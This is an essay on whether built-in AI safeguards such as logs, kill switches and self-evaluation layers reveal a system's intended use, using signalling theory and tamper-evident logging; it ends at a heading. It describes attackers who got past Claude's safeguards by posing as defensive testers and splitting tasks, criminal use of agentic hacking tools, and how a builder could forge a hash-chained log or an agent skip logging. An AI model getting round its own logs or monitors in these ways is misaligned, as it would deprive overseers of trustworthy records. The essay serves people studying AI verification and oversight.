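# Can Built-in Safeguards Serve as Credible Evidence of an AI System's Intended Use?

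## What is being claimed when a safeguard is offered as proof of purpose?

AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision. They run commands on computers, change files and make payments, and armed forces are putting them into weapons. People outside the organisation that builds or runs such a system often want to know what it is for, but they cannot directly observe the intentions of the people in charge. Builders tend to answer that the system keeps records, that somebody can switch it off, and that it checks its own actions against rules. People can easily conclude from these safeguards that the system is meant for harmless work. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on what the safeguards do and who else has a reason to install them.

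A safeguard is any feature a developer builds into an AI system to record, limit, stop or check what the system does. Three kinds come up often.

A log records a system's inputs, outputs and actions. A security team can use it to investigate an incident, but logging alone does not prevent one.

A kill switch lets someone stop or disable a system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares it to the emergency shutdown equipment in refineries and chemical plants. It can work at many levels, from the power supply of a single chip to a network connection, and someone other than the system's developer or owner can hold it. US policymakers have recently proposed requiring kill switches, and some proposals would let officials order their use.

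A self-evaluation layer is a component, often a second model, that checks a system's planned or finished actions against written rules and flags or blocks violations. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a closely related safeguard, in which automated classifiers monitor use of the company's coding model for signs of suspicious hacking activity.

### Two agents with the same features

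An agent is a program in which a language model plans a series of steps and carries them out with software tools. Two hypothetical network-security agents run on the same commercially available model. A security firm sells the first, the defence agent, to companies that want to find and fix holes in their own networks. A criminal group builds the second, the intrusion agent, to get into other people's networks. Each agent writes a log and has a kill switch and a self-evaluation layer.

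The criminal group did not add these features as a disguise, or at least it had no need to. They are useful to it:

| Feature | What the security firm gets from it | What the criminal group gets from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | Clients can review what the agent found and changed | The group can see which break-ins worked and resume them later |
| Kill switch | Staff can halt a scan that is slowing down a live server | The group can halt an agent that is making enough noise to get caught |
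| Self-evaluation layer | It blocks actions outside the network the client agreed to | It blocks actions likely to trip an alarm or hit the group's own machines |

An inspector with a checklist would tick the same three boxes for both.

In 2026, attackers misused CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weak points. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), the project's description promised human oversight and an "auditable workspace", and a notice told users to test only systems they owned or had explicit authorisation to test. The Russian security company Kaspersky found the tool in a campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America, where intruders used it to go from first reconnaissance to control of whole network domains. ThreatBook,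 the Chinese company that had acquired the tool in late September, withdrew the open-source version at the end of November. By then the project had more than 1,300 forks (copies that others can develop separately), and independent ones stayed online.

That account gives no evidence that the tool's developers wanted any of this, and the oversight features may have accurately reflected their intentions. But everyone who downloaded the software got the same features, so no one could learn anything from them about the people who ran it.

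The same point applies to a second tool, Cairn. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), a report from the security company NorForge, identified more than 20 Cairn control panels that their operators had left open to the internet and that were probably part of malicious campaigns. It also found a considerable number of apparently legitimate operations, run by testers simulating attacks, that had exposed their panels in the same way. The panels revealed a good deal about purpose because they showed whom the operators had targeted, how they directed the agents, and what they did once inside. A list of the tool's features would not have helped distinguish the two groups.

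### Capability, tendencies, intended use and actual use

Arguments about safeguards often go wrong because they run together four different facts about a system.

Capability is what the system can do. Its tendencies are what it is inclined to do when it has several options. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) call these propensities in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* and provide tests for 28 of them, including risk aversion and cooperativeness. They measure propensities because comparing a system's capabilities with a task's demands is not enough to predict its behaviour. Intended use is what the builder or operator means the system to do, and actual use is what it ends up doing.

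The defence agent and the intrusion agent have much the same capabilities, since finding a hole in a network takes the same skill for either purpose. Their tendencies probably overlap heavily too, because they share a model, though instructions and further training could make them behave differently. They differ in intended use and, once deployed, in actual use. A single system's tendencies can also conflict with its intended use. An honest firm might sell a defence agent that tends to go beyond the network it has permission to test, causing harm the firm never intended.

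A self-evaluation layer catches actions that the model tends to take but should not. A kill switch stops actual use, and a log records it. Intended use is what people mean the system to be used for, and none of these features directly controls or records that, so an outsider has to infer it.

People's statements about their purpose are poor evidence of it, though they are the simplest to use. A false statement is as easy to make as a true one (economists call this cheap talk). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has described an espionage campaign in which the attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was doing defensive testing. They also broke the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent on its own. Single actions can be ambiguous too. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which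 could be the start of a repair or of a break-in.

A built-in safeguard seems appealing as evidence because writing the code takes more effort than stating an intention. The theory of costly signals addresses whether that effort is enough to deter a dishonest builder.

### Reducing harm and revealing purpose

A vendor who points to a kill switch may be claiming that it reduces harm or that it shows what the builder intends. These claims need different evidence.

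Comparing the same system with and without a feature shows whether the feature reduces harm. Whether the feature reveals purpose depends on how often builders with harmless plans include it compared with builders with harmful plans. The ratio of these two frequencies, called the likelihood ratio, determines how much an observer should revise their belief about a builder's purpose. If both kinds of builder include the feature equally often, the ratio is one and the observer should not revise that belief, however well the feature works.

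A safeguard can make a system safer without showing what the system is for. Good brakes on a getaway car protect pedestrians, but the car is still used for robbery. Similarly, a reliable kill switch on the intrusion agent might reduce harm by sparing a bystander's server, even if the agent was built for illegal break-ins. Conversely, if the security firm let an inspector call its clients and confirm that each of them ordered the tests, the inspector would learn a good deal about the agent's purpose, though the agent would be no safer.

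The usual mistake is to treat evidence that a system is safe as evidence of its intended use. For example, when a vendor stops an agent on stage with one keystroke, the audience concludes that the vendor has good intentions, though the demonstration shows only that the agent can be stopped.

Many ordinary AI agents appear to lack some of these safeguards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent, ten gave users detailed traces of its actions, and nine had no documented guardrails. Some products may have features that their developers didn't document. Still, these are mostly office assistants, browser tools and workflow builders from established companies, so the absence of a safeguard is hardly a sign of bad intent. The underlying model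 is also little help in judging intent, since nearly all the agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

A matching count for malicious agents would be hard to assemble because their builders rarely publish manuals, so nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio directly. The available evidence does not suggest that the ratio is large, since many harmless products lack the features and at least one tool that intruders favoured advertised them.

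Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries they tried to fill in. They suspect mild "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level frameworks but selectively release the evidence needed to assess the risk. Their criticism concerns safety claims, but if outsiders often cannot establish even that a safeguard works, they are in a weak position to infer the builder's plans from it.

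### Who wants the evidence

Several kinds of receiver would act on good evidence of a system's purpose. A regulator would use it to decide which systems to approve, restrict or investigate, and a customer would use it to decide whether to give an agent unrestricted access to its network. A rival state would use it to decide whether to build a system to counter the other side's or, at the extreme, to attack before that system is ready. A competitor would use it to judge whether it can be careful without losing ground to a firm that may not be.

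Evidence good enough for a purchasing department could be far too weak for a defence ministry, because the ministry's mistakes can do more harm. A customer who trusts the wrong vendor loses data, while a state that wrongly distrusts its neighbour may start the arms race it feared.

Companies that supply models also have to judge claims about intended use, and a security firm and a criminal group would both like to use the strongest model available. For its Daybreak security products, OpenAI vets applicants before relaxing the model's refusals. It considers their identity, risk, intended use case and ability to strengthen security more widely, and it permits work only on systems that the user owns or has explicit authorisation to test. For one of its specialised models, it also verifies a required security setup. Most of these checks concern who the applicant is and whose network is the target.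 An applicant could still lie about the use case, but inventing a verifiable organisation takes more work than adding a log to a system.

### Brundage's account of benignness

What would an outsider have to know before calling a system harmless? Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, tried to spell this out shortly before the US election of November 2024. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI, defines credibly signalling benignness as demonstrating that an AI system, or an organisation that develops or deploys one, "is not a significant danger to third parties". Outsiders should have high confidence in four things:

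1. The developer or deployer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable others to cause one, or keep such lax security that thieves could take its technology and cause one.
2. Its statements about how it evaluates and reduces risks are complete and accurate.
3. Its statements about how people use its technology, and about the restrictions on that use, are complete and accurate.
4. It is not currently planning to harm others on purpose, and if that changed, visible signs would appear early enough for others to respond.

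Brundage considered the term "safety" instead but rejected it, because in AI it often means avoiding accidents, and malicious use had to be included. The distinction matters because kill switches and self-evaluation layers mostly help with accidents. Logs can help an auditor check statements about use. Of the conditions on the list, only the one about plans concerns purpose, and a builder could satisfy all the others without satisfying it. For example, an army might develop a weapon carefully, describe it accurately, and intend to use it on its neighbour. The condition about plans also covers the future, which a description of today's product cannot cover.

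The conditions are hard to meet because AI is a general-purpose technology, and the same system can be used in ways that harm outsiders and in ways that do not. Brundage points out that verification is difficult even for something as narrow as a car, and cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software ran the full pollution controls only when it detected a laboratory test. Builders of some narrow devices can at least show that the device cannot cause serious harm. The security firm cannot show this for its defence agent, because an agent that could not find a way into a network would be useless to its clients.

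Brundage also argues that big organisations will remain under suspicion even when particular projects of theirs check out, unless somebody can rule out large secret projects by tracking the computing power they would need. Brundage is still fairly hopeful, because AI depends on inputs that others can track, many of the harms pass through physical things such as weapons platforms or DNA synthesis equipment, and decision-makers respond to incentives, which might include rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims. But Brundage concedes that no testing the industry had done before releasing a model came close to this standard. Some builders will not want to meet it. An army may prefer to look threatening to deter an enemy, or may be unwilling to limit its own options, so a failure to signal benignness is also ambiguous.

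Disclosing the information that would show a system is benign may also compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Feldgoise and colleagues work, had noted in 2023 that costly signals in AI put transparency in tension with privacy and security. The defence agent's full log, for example, would show an attacker every weakness in a client's network, and the rules in its self-evaluation layer would show what that layer fails to catch.

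Brundage suggests some ways around this. Neutral auditors could vouch for a claim without releasing the evidence behind it. A law could require every company to disclose the same information, so that none takes the commercial risk alone. Rivals could exchange information gradually, each revealing more as the other does. Without such an arrangement, the security firm has a legitimate reason to refuse to show its logs, and a criminal group posing as a security firm can give the same reason.

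## When does a signal separate honest builders from dishonest ones?

If an honest firm and a criminal group can offer the same excuse, an outsider needs to find something only the honest firm would do. Economists and political scientists have studied such acts for about half a century, mostly in job markets and between rival states. In their terms, the builder is the sender, the outsider is the receiver, and a signal is anything the sender says or does that might change the receiver's mind.

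### Talk that costs nothing

The simplest signal is a plain statement. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something the receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. The receiver can learn more when their preferences are more alike.

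A small example shows why the message becomes vague. An agent's risk is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The customer wants restrictions that exactly match the risk, while the vendor, who knows the risk, wants them 0.1 lighter. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the restrictions it wants and the ones it gets. If the customer took exact figures at face value, the vendor would always understate the risk by 0.1. The customer would learn to add 0.1 back, the vendor would understate the risk by more, and exact figures would no longer tell the customer what the risk is.

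The vendor can still communicate credibly with two words. It says "low" when the risk is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above, and the customer sets restrictions at the middle of the range that word covers, 0.35 or 0.85. A vendor whose agent has a risk of exactly 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching words. But if the vendor wanted restrictions at least 0.25 lighter than the risk, it would say "low" at almost any level of risk, and the customer would ignore the report.

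A criminal group's preferences differ so much from its victim's that its claim that an agent is for defensive testing carries no weight by itself.

### Paying to be believed

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, examined signals that cost something to send. In his example, an employer cannot tell before hiring whether an applicant will produce 1 unit of value or 2. Applicants can buy education, and an amount *y* costs the less productive ones *y* but the more productive ones only *y*/2, because they find studying easier. Education does not make anyone in the example better at the job, so it is useful to the employer only as a signal.

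Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *y*\* of education is one of the productive applicants. It pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. Education beyond *y*\* doesn't raise an applicant's pay further, and any amount below *y*\* earns the same as none, so each applicant chooses either *y*\* or no education.

- A less productive applicant would earn 2 − *y*\* with the education and 1 without it, and so stays away if *y*\* is more than 1.
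- A more productive applicant would earn 2 − *y*\*/2 with it and 1 without it, and so buys it if *y*\* is less than 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and each new round of hiring confirms the employer's belief. Economists call this a separating outcome. They call it pooling when both kinds of sender act alike and the receiver learns nothing from the act.

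The same reasoning gives a general test for any signal, including a safeguard. A signal separates honest senders from dishonest ones when

*cost to an honest sender* < *reward for being believed* < *cost to a dishonest sender*.

In Spence's example the reward is the pay rise of 1, and the two costs are *y*\*/2 and *y*\*.

A signal can fail to separate honest senders from dishonest ones even when it costs the dishonest ones more. Spence showed this by supposing that education came only in amounts of one unit or three. Three units would cost the productive applicants 1.5, which is more than the pay rise of 1. One unit would cost the less productive applicants exactly 1, so it would not reliably deter them. Safeguards often come in fixed amounts too. A builder either keeps a log or doesn't, and there may be no version of the log that is worth its cost to honest builders but not to dishonest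 ones.

### A log, with and without a reader

To apply the test to a safeguard, suppose a builder gains 10 units from being trusted. An honest builder loses 2 units by keeping a log on its own servers. A dishonest builder loses 3, perhaps because the file could cause it trouble if the police found it. Both losses are far below 10, so both builders keep a log, and an outsider can't use it to tell them apart.

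Now suppose an outsider can read the log, though the logging software may be identical to before. The outsider catches misuse with probability 0.6, and a builder caught misusing its system loses 20 in penalties and business. The dishonest builder's expected loss is 0.6 × 20 = 12, which brings its total cost to 15. This is more than trust is worth, so the dishonest builder drops out. The honest builder still pays 2 and stays in.

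Any chance of detection above 0.35 would be enough to deter the dishonest builder, since 3 + 0.35 × 20 = 10, so the outsider doesn't need to be especially perceptive. The arrangement is more vulnerable to a larger reward. If trust were worth 16, the dishonest builder would find the risk worth taking.

The reward may also differ between the two builders. A criminal group that expects to steal 50 once it gets inside a client's network would readily accept a cost of 15. In that case, whether the signal separates the builders depends on how each one's cost compares with its own reward. This is a problem for the receivers with the most to lose, because the builders they most fear may also gain the most from their trust.

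Letting others read the log can be costly for the honest builder too. If the log exposes weaknesses in clients' networks, a security firm that shares it might lose clients worth 9. Its total cost would then be 11, and it would refuse. The dishonest builder would also refuse, so the two would pool again, this time without the safeguard.

| Arrangement | Cost to honest builder | Cost to dishonest builder | Who accepts it when trust is worth 10 |
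| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builder keeps its own log | 2 | 3 | Both |
| Outsider reads the log | 2 | 15 | Honest builder only |
| Outsider reads the log, and clients object | 11 | 15 | Neither |

False alarms would have a similar effect. If an outsider wrongly accused one honest builder in ten, and each accused builder lost the same 20, an honest builder's expected loss would rise by 2.

### Who has to bear the cost

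A credible signal must be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not cost an honest one anything, according to *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026), a study of how states signal their intentions. People often take a large expense as proof of sincerity, but the amount a company spends on safeguards matters only if a company with worse plans would have refused to spend it.

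In Spence's model, raising the education threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 makes productive applicants get more education without improving the sorting, because 1.1 already keeps the others out. Similarly, if a regulator adds requirements after the dishonest builders have dropped out, the additions burden only the honest ones.

The best signal on this account is a commitment that harms the sender only if the sender breaks it. Yoder argues that such commitments are easier to find for threats than for reassurance, where a state tries to convince another that their goals are compatible. A leader who makes a public threat suffers politically only for backing down, so a leader who means it risks nothing. Reassurance usually harms even a sincere state. If it cuts its army to calm one neighbour, it becomes weaker against all the others. Sincere states may therefore send only weak signals, which insincere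 states can copy.

Builders who want to show that their systems are harmless need to reassure others, and a security firm whose clients object to sharing the log has the same difficulty as a state that fears its other neighbours. Yoder's comparison is based on the kinds of signal that scholars have proposed, and Yoder acknowledges that how often states use each kind is an empirical question. The logic is therefore safer to apply to AI builders than any estimate of how often reassurance fails.

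Openness would be much more informative if it had no downside. Yoder recounts an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that when a strong signal has no downside for a sincere sender, a sender who chooses a weak one reveals its insincerity, because a sincere sender would have gone as far as possible. If builders could open their logs without harming anyone, a builder who opened only a tenth of its log would look suspicious. But confidentiality gives honest builders a reason to stop at a tenth too.

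Yoder describes another obstacle that applies well to safeguards. A receiver often cannot tell which of the sender's concerns motivated a cooperative act, and a sender with hostile goals has reason to keep its motive unclear. An army, for example, may install a kill switch only to avoid killing its own soldiers.

### Signals and indices

A few years before Spence wrote, the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished evidence that is easy to fake from evidence that is hard to fake. Snyder's survey of Jervis's work, *Robert Jervis*, explains that signals of intention are easy to send, while indices are "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake". Spence borrowed the two terms but defined them slightly differently. He called a visible characteristic a signal if the sender can alter it and an index if the sender cannot, as with age or an existing criminal record.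 He also noted that some characteristics people could change still work as indices, because changing them would not be worthwhile. Owning a house is an example when someone applies for a loan.

Some animal signals are hard to fake, and others can be copied. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a paper on how AI developers convey good intentions, describes how Thomson's gazelles leap high when they see a predator. A slow gazelle can't do this well, so the leap is good evidence that the animal would be hard to catch. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have the same colours and get the same protection. Rosenstock treats the difference as one of degree, and argues that making a signal costly and making it hard to fake affect incentives in much the same way.

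Most built-in safeguards are fairly easy to fake, since a developer can add a log or a rule-checking model in an afternoon and remove it the next day. A security firm's ten years of work for clients who can be phoned to confirm it is closer to an index, a signal that is hard to fake because it is tied to what it shows. The targets visible in the exposed control panels of the hacking tool Cairn were also closer to an index, because an intruder cannot operate without targets. Even a good index must be linked to the present, because a criminal group could buy a dormant company with a clean record.

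### From costs to beliefs

Real builders will not separate as neatly as those in these models. Some honest builders will lack a feature, and some dishonest ones will include it because they expect to escape detection. The receiver then needs to know how much the feature should shift its beliefs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 systems are malign, so the receiver puts the chance that a given system is malign at 10% before looking at any features. A weak feature, such as a log that the builder keeps to itself, appears in 90% of the benign systems and 80% of the malign ones. A strong feature, such as a log that an outsider reads, appears in 90% of the benign systems but only 10% of the malign ones, because most malign builders would not accept it.

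| What the receiver sees | Benign systems | Malign systems | Chance that the system is malign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak feature present | 810 | 80 | 9% |
| Weak feature absent | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| Strong feature present | 810 | 10 | about 1% |
| Strong feature absent | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Seeing the weak feature lowers the receiver's estimate only from 10% to 9%. Its absence nearly doubles the estimate, although most systems without it are still benign. The strong feature is reassuring, and its absence is alarming enough to put ninety honest builders under suspicion along with the ninety dishonest ones that refused it. An honest builder with a good reason for refusing will find this unfair.

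Likelihood ratios give the same results more quickly. The weak feature's ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, and the strong one's is 90/10, or 9. The odds that a system is benign start at 9 to 1. Multiplying them by 1.125 gives about 10 to 1, and multiplying by 9 gives 81 to 1.

The receiver's conclusion also depends on its initial estimate. A defence ministry that sees a 50% chance that a rival's system is malign would lower that to 47% after seeing the weak feature, or to 10% after seeing the strong one, which is still where the receiver in the table began.

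### Why three safeguards may count as one

A log is weak evidence by itself, and adding a kill switch and a self-evaluation layer doesn't strengthen the vendor's case much, even under favourable assumptions. If each of the three had a likelihood ratio of 1.125, and having one made a builder of either kind no more likely to have the others, the ratios would multiply to about 1.42. The chance that the system is malign would then fall from 10% to about 7%.

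In practice, systems are likely to have several of these features together, because a software framework may include them all or a customer may require them all. To judge what the kill switch adds, the receiver has to compare how common kill switches are among benign and malign builders who already have a log. If 98% of those benign builders and 97% of the malign ones had a kill switch, seeing one would lower the chance that the system is malign from 9.0% to 8.9%.

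Stronger evidence can overlap in the same way. Two audits that each have a ratio of 9 and fail for unrelated reasons would take the figure from 10% to about 0.1%. But if both auditors rely on the same log, a builder who forges it well enough to fool one will probably fool the other, and the figure stays near 1%. A receiver would learn more from evidence that a dishonest builder would have to fake separately, such as a log and a client's own account of what it ordered.

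### When the feature becomes the test

A feature can also lose its value as evidence because receivers have started to rely on it. Before anyone rewards a log, a malign builder has no reason to keep one except for its own use. Suppose 20% of malign builders do, compared with 90% of benign ones. A survey at that point would find that only 2.4% of the systems with a log were malign. Customers read the survey and begin to insist on logs. Having one is now worth 10 and costs a malign builder 3, so most of the malign builders without a log add one. Once 80% of malign builders have one, the malign share of systems with a log rises to 9%, and the survey is out of date.

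Rosenstock connects this with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Rewarding a signal makes it less reliable if people can earn the reward without having the quality it stood for. In a well-known story, a British colonial bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

*Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a similar case on gig-work platforms, which let workers state for free how many hours a week they had available. The indicator worked at first, and workers who said they had plenty of time got more invitations and were more likely to sign contracts. Eventually 88.6% of workers marked themselves as available for 30 hours or more, however busy they were, and those who claimed to be free full-time accepted invitations barely more often than the rest. Building a safeguard takes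 more work than ticking a box, but coding models have narrowed the difference because they can write a logging module in minutes.

Spence's model shows why an uninformative requirement can last. Suppose that half the applicants are productive, and that the employer assumes anyone below an education threshold is unproductive and pays them 1. It treats everyone else as average and pays them 1.5. If reaching the threshold costs the less productive applicants under 0.5, everyone does it. The employer learns nothing but never sees anything that contradicts its beliefs. Spence concluded that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". A safeguard checklist could survive in the same way, with every vendor complying because any that didn't would be at a disadvantage.

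A safeguard's usefulness also weakens it as a signal. Spence observed that if education raised productivity enough relative to its cost, everyone would invest heavily in it and it might stop working as a signal. Logs help criminals as well as security firms, so a criminal group may gain more from a log it holds itself than it spends on keeping it. Making the log cheaper and more helpful improves the product but can make it weaker evidence of purpose.

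### Four ways of paying

Costs also differ in when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on its later conduct. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) uses these two distinctions to extend an older theory that included only sunk costs and tied hands. The table uses the extended theory to classify safeguards and some arrangements that might accompany them.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | An example for an AI builder |
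| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | Now | No | Writing the logging code |
| Instalment | Later | No | Storing the logs and paying staff to review them |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A contract that lets an outsider read the logs and fines the builder for misuse |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the sender can recover the cost by keeping its word | A deposit that the builder gets back after a clean audit |

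Quek illustrates the first two with an American nuclear base abroad. The cost of building the base is sunk, and the United States pays the cost of running it in instalments for as long as the base stays open. Both may help persuade an ally that the United States will defend it, but the ally has to guess whether the instalments will continue.

Most of what a vendor can show in a demonstration is a sunk cost. The security firm and the criminal group pay about the same for the code, and neither gets the money back by behaving well. Instalments look better because they require continuing effort, but a criminal group that plans to disappear after three months can promise five years of log reviews and pay for very few of them. Quek recognises this weakness and suggests that a sender who could stop paying may also need to tie its hands. The deposit and the contract are more promising because what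 the builder pays depends on what it does, so both need someone outside the builder's control who can detect a breach and enforce the consequence.

Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find the four kinds of signal. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made a signal more convincing only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. The results don't show whether these costs would deter dishonest senders, so a small deposit might impress customers more than it should.

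In October 2023, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the same four categories to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report from CSET. One of its three case studies dealt with companies and how they signal their intentions when they develop and release large language models. The other two covered military AI and the American government's promotion of AI that respects democratic values. The authors sorted possible measures as follows:

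- Public commitments to test and evaluate models tie the sender's hands.
- Licensing and registration requirements, and large investments in testing facilities, are sunk costs.
- Sustained verification of AI systems, and accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres, are instalment costs.
- Investments in more interpretable models, meaning models whose workings people can understand more easily, are reducible costs.

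This is a useful list of what a company could do, but the categories describe the burden a signal places on its sender and do not establish that a dishonest sender would refuse to bear it. A licensing requirement applies to every company the law covers, whatever its plans, so compliance by itself reveals little. A malign builder might also want an interpretable model, since it would want its system to be reliable. A public promise to test models ties a company's hands only if somebody would notice a broken promise and penalize the company for it. Sustained verification has the best chance of separating builders, because it resembles the log that an outsider reads.

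The paper defines costly signals as those for which the sender loses something if it backs down or breaks its word. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs badly, because the sender has already lost the sunk money whether or not it keeps its word.

They also caution that companies may weigh losses differently from governments. In practice, the loss set at 20 in the log example would depend on the builder. Public embarrassment could seriously hurt a firm that sells to hospitals, while an anonymous developer with no customers to lose might not be hurt at all. To judge whether a penalty would distinguish honest builders from dishonest ones, a receiver has to estimate how much it would hurt the particular builder under suspicion.

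### When talk is enough

One objection to this emphasis on cost is that people learn from free statements all the time, which Sobel and Crawford's model allows for. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) describe the two extremes. If sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which talk reveals everything, but if one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver does no better than by ignoring what the sender says.

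Clients can often believe a security firm without a costly signal, because they and the firm want the same thing. When the firm warns that Tuesday's scan may slow down a server, the client can believe it because both want the server to keep running. But the client can rely on this shared interest only because it has already decided that the firm really is a security firm. Someone trying to establish a system's intended use does not yet know whether the builder shares their interests, and a criminal group will say that it does.

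Statements that cost nothing to make can sometimes inform even an adversary. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a study of bargaining between states, points out that a threat may damage the whole relationship between two countries, including matters unrelated to the dispute. A state that cares little about the dispute has reason to avoid that risk, so the threat carries information even though uttering it costs nothing. Yoder describes another of Trager's models, in which a state bargains over two issues and gives up its chance of winning concessions on one by honestly saying that the other matters more. In both cases the cost comes from the receiver's response, and Yoder concludes that credible cheap talk works fundamentally like a costly signal.

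Receivers can use this because they choose how to respond. A model provider might ask applicants what they intend to do, then grant access that suits only that purpose. An applicant who says that it defends its clients' networks would get a model that works only on networks whose owners have confirmed the job. That access might be worth 10 to a security firm but only 2 to a criminal group, which needs to get into networks whose owners would never confirm the job. If applying costs each of them 3, the security firm applies and the criminal group doesn't. The provider has separated them by making a false answer less valuable, without making it more costly. This result depends on the restriction holding after the applicant has the model.

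## What can an activity log prove?

The chance that an outsider will read a log can deter a dishonest builder, but only if the builder can't secretly edit the log first. The usual remedy is a tamper-evident log, in which a later change leaves a mismatch that an outsider can find. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on recording what AI agents do, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

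### How a tamper-evident log works

The method depends on a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short code called a hash. The same record always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two records that share a hash, or to recover a record from its hash.

1. The logging software writes an entry.
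2. It calculates a hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash, and stores the result beside the entry. Each hash therefore depends on every entry so far.
3. From time to time it signs the latest hash with a secret key and sends it to an outsider, along with the number of entries. The signature stops the builder from later denying that it sent that hash.
4. To check the log, the outsider gets a copy, recalculates every hash from the beginning, and compares the last one with the hash it already holds.

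Suppose the security firm's defence agent makes three log entries, and each kind of entry has a code number. A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry's code number and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 100 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scanned the web server | 214 | 7 × 100 + 214 = 914 | 914 |
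| 2. Copied the payroll file | 583 | 7 × 914 + 583 = 6,981 | 981 |
| 3. Closed the connection | 102 | 7 × 981 + 102 = 6,969 | 969 |

The firm signs 969 and gives it to an auditor. To hide the copying, someone at the firm later changes entry 2 to "Read the public home page", which has the number 417. The hash stored beside the entry is still 981, but the auditor calculates 815, so the chain breaks at entry 2. A more careful forger would also replace the stored hashes with 815 and 807. The log would then be internally consistent, and only the auditor's copy of 969 would reveal the change.

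Real systems work much the same way, but their hashes are too long for anyone to find a match by trial and error. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that decides which tools an agent may use and stores a sequence number, the previous hash and a new hash with each decision. The system's checking software can report whether the first break comes from a gap in the sequence, a wrong link or an altered entry.

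The outsider needs the number of entries because cutting off the end of a valid chain leaves a shorter valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) makes this point. It describes a system that screens AI agents' genetic designs for biosecurity risks and accepts an outside copy of the last hash and the count. But the current release doesn't run an outside store, so anyone who controls both the log and the checking software can rewrite the chain undetected.

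Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes how to protect a log on a computer that an intruder might take over. The computer replaces its secret key after every entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder who arrives at noon cannot forge the morning's entries. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing can protect later entries, because the computer will then write whatever the intruder wants. The guarantee therefore covers only entries made before an untrusted party controls the computer. When an outsider doubts the builder's own purpose, there may be no such entries, because the builder has controlled the computer from the start.

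### Integrity, completeness, truth and interpretability

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the software wrote them, and it is complete if it leaves nothing out. It is true if the entries describe what happened, and interpretable, for the purposes of judging intended use, if a reader can infer the builder's purpose from them. Hash chains and signatures secure only integrity, as the toy example shows:

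| What the firm does | Hash it lodges | Hash the auditor calculates | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logs all three actions | 969 | 969 | Pass |
| Rewrites entry 2 afterwards | 969 | 807 | Fail |
| Never logs the copying | 500 | 500 | Pass |
| Logs "Read the public home page" from the start | 807 | 807 | Pass |

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a study of accountability for AI agents, tested five kinds of log tampering, including deleting, reordering and forging entries, and detected the tampering in all 500 trials. But the simulated attacker lacked the secret key, which a builder who tampers with its own log would normally have. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept within the operator's organisation may reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

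*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) calls completeness "an explicit non-goal" and guarantees only the integrity of events that reach the recorder.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a signed log cannot establish its own completeness. Suppose a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm, and the agent's log contains three emails, all approved. Those may be the only emails the agent sent, or it may have sent a fourth without approval and not logged it. The log and its signature would be the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the log can distinguish them.

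A second record could reveal a problem that the log's own checks miss. In Zhao's invented teaching example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, lists four. Because of this mismatch, the auditor shouldn't accept the firm's claim yet, though it doesn't show who is at fault. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account.

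The claim that every email the agent sent was approved is easier to disprove than to prove. One email that the agent certainly sent, and that is missing from a complete record of approvals, shows that the claim is false. Proving the claim requires evidence about every email.

### When an agent's software writes its own record

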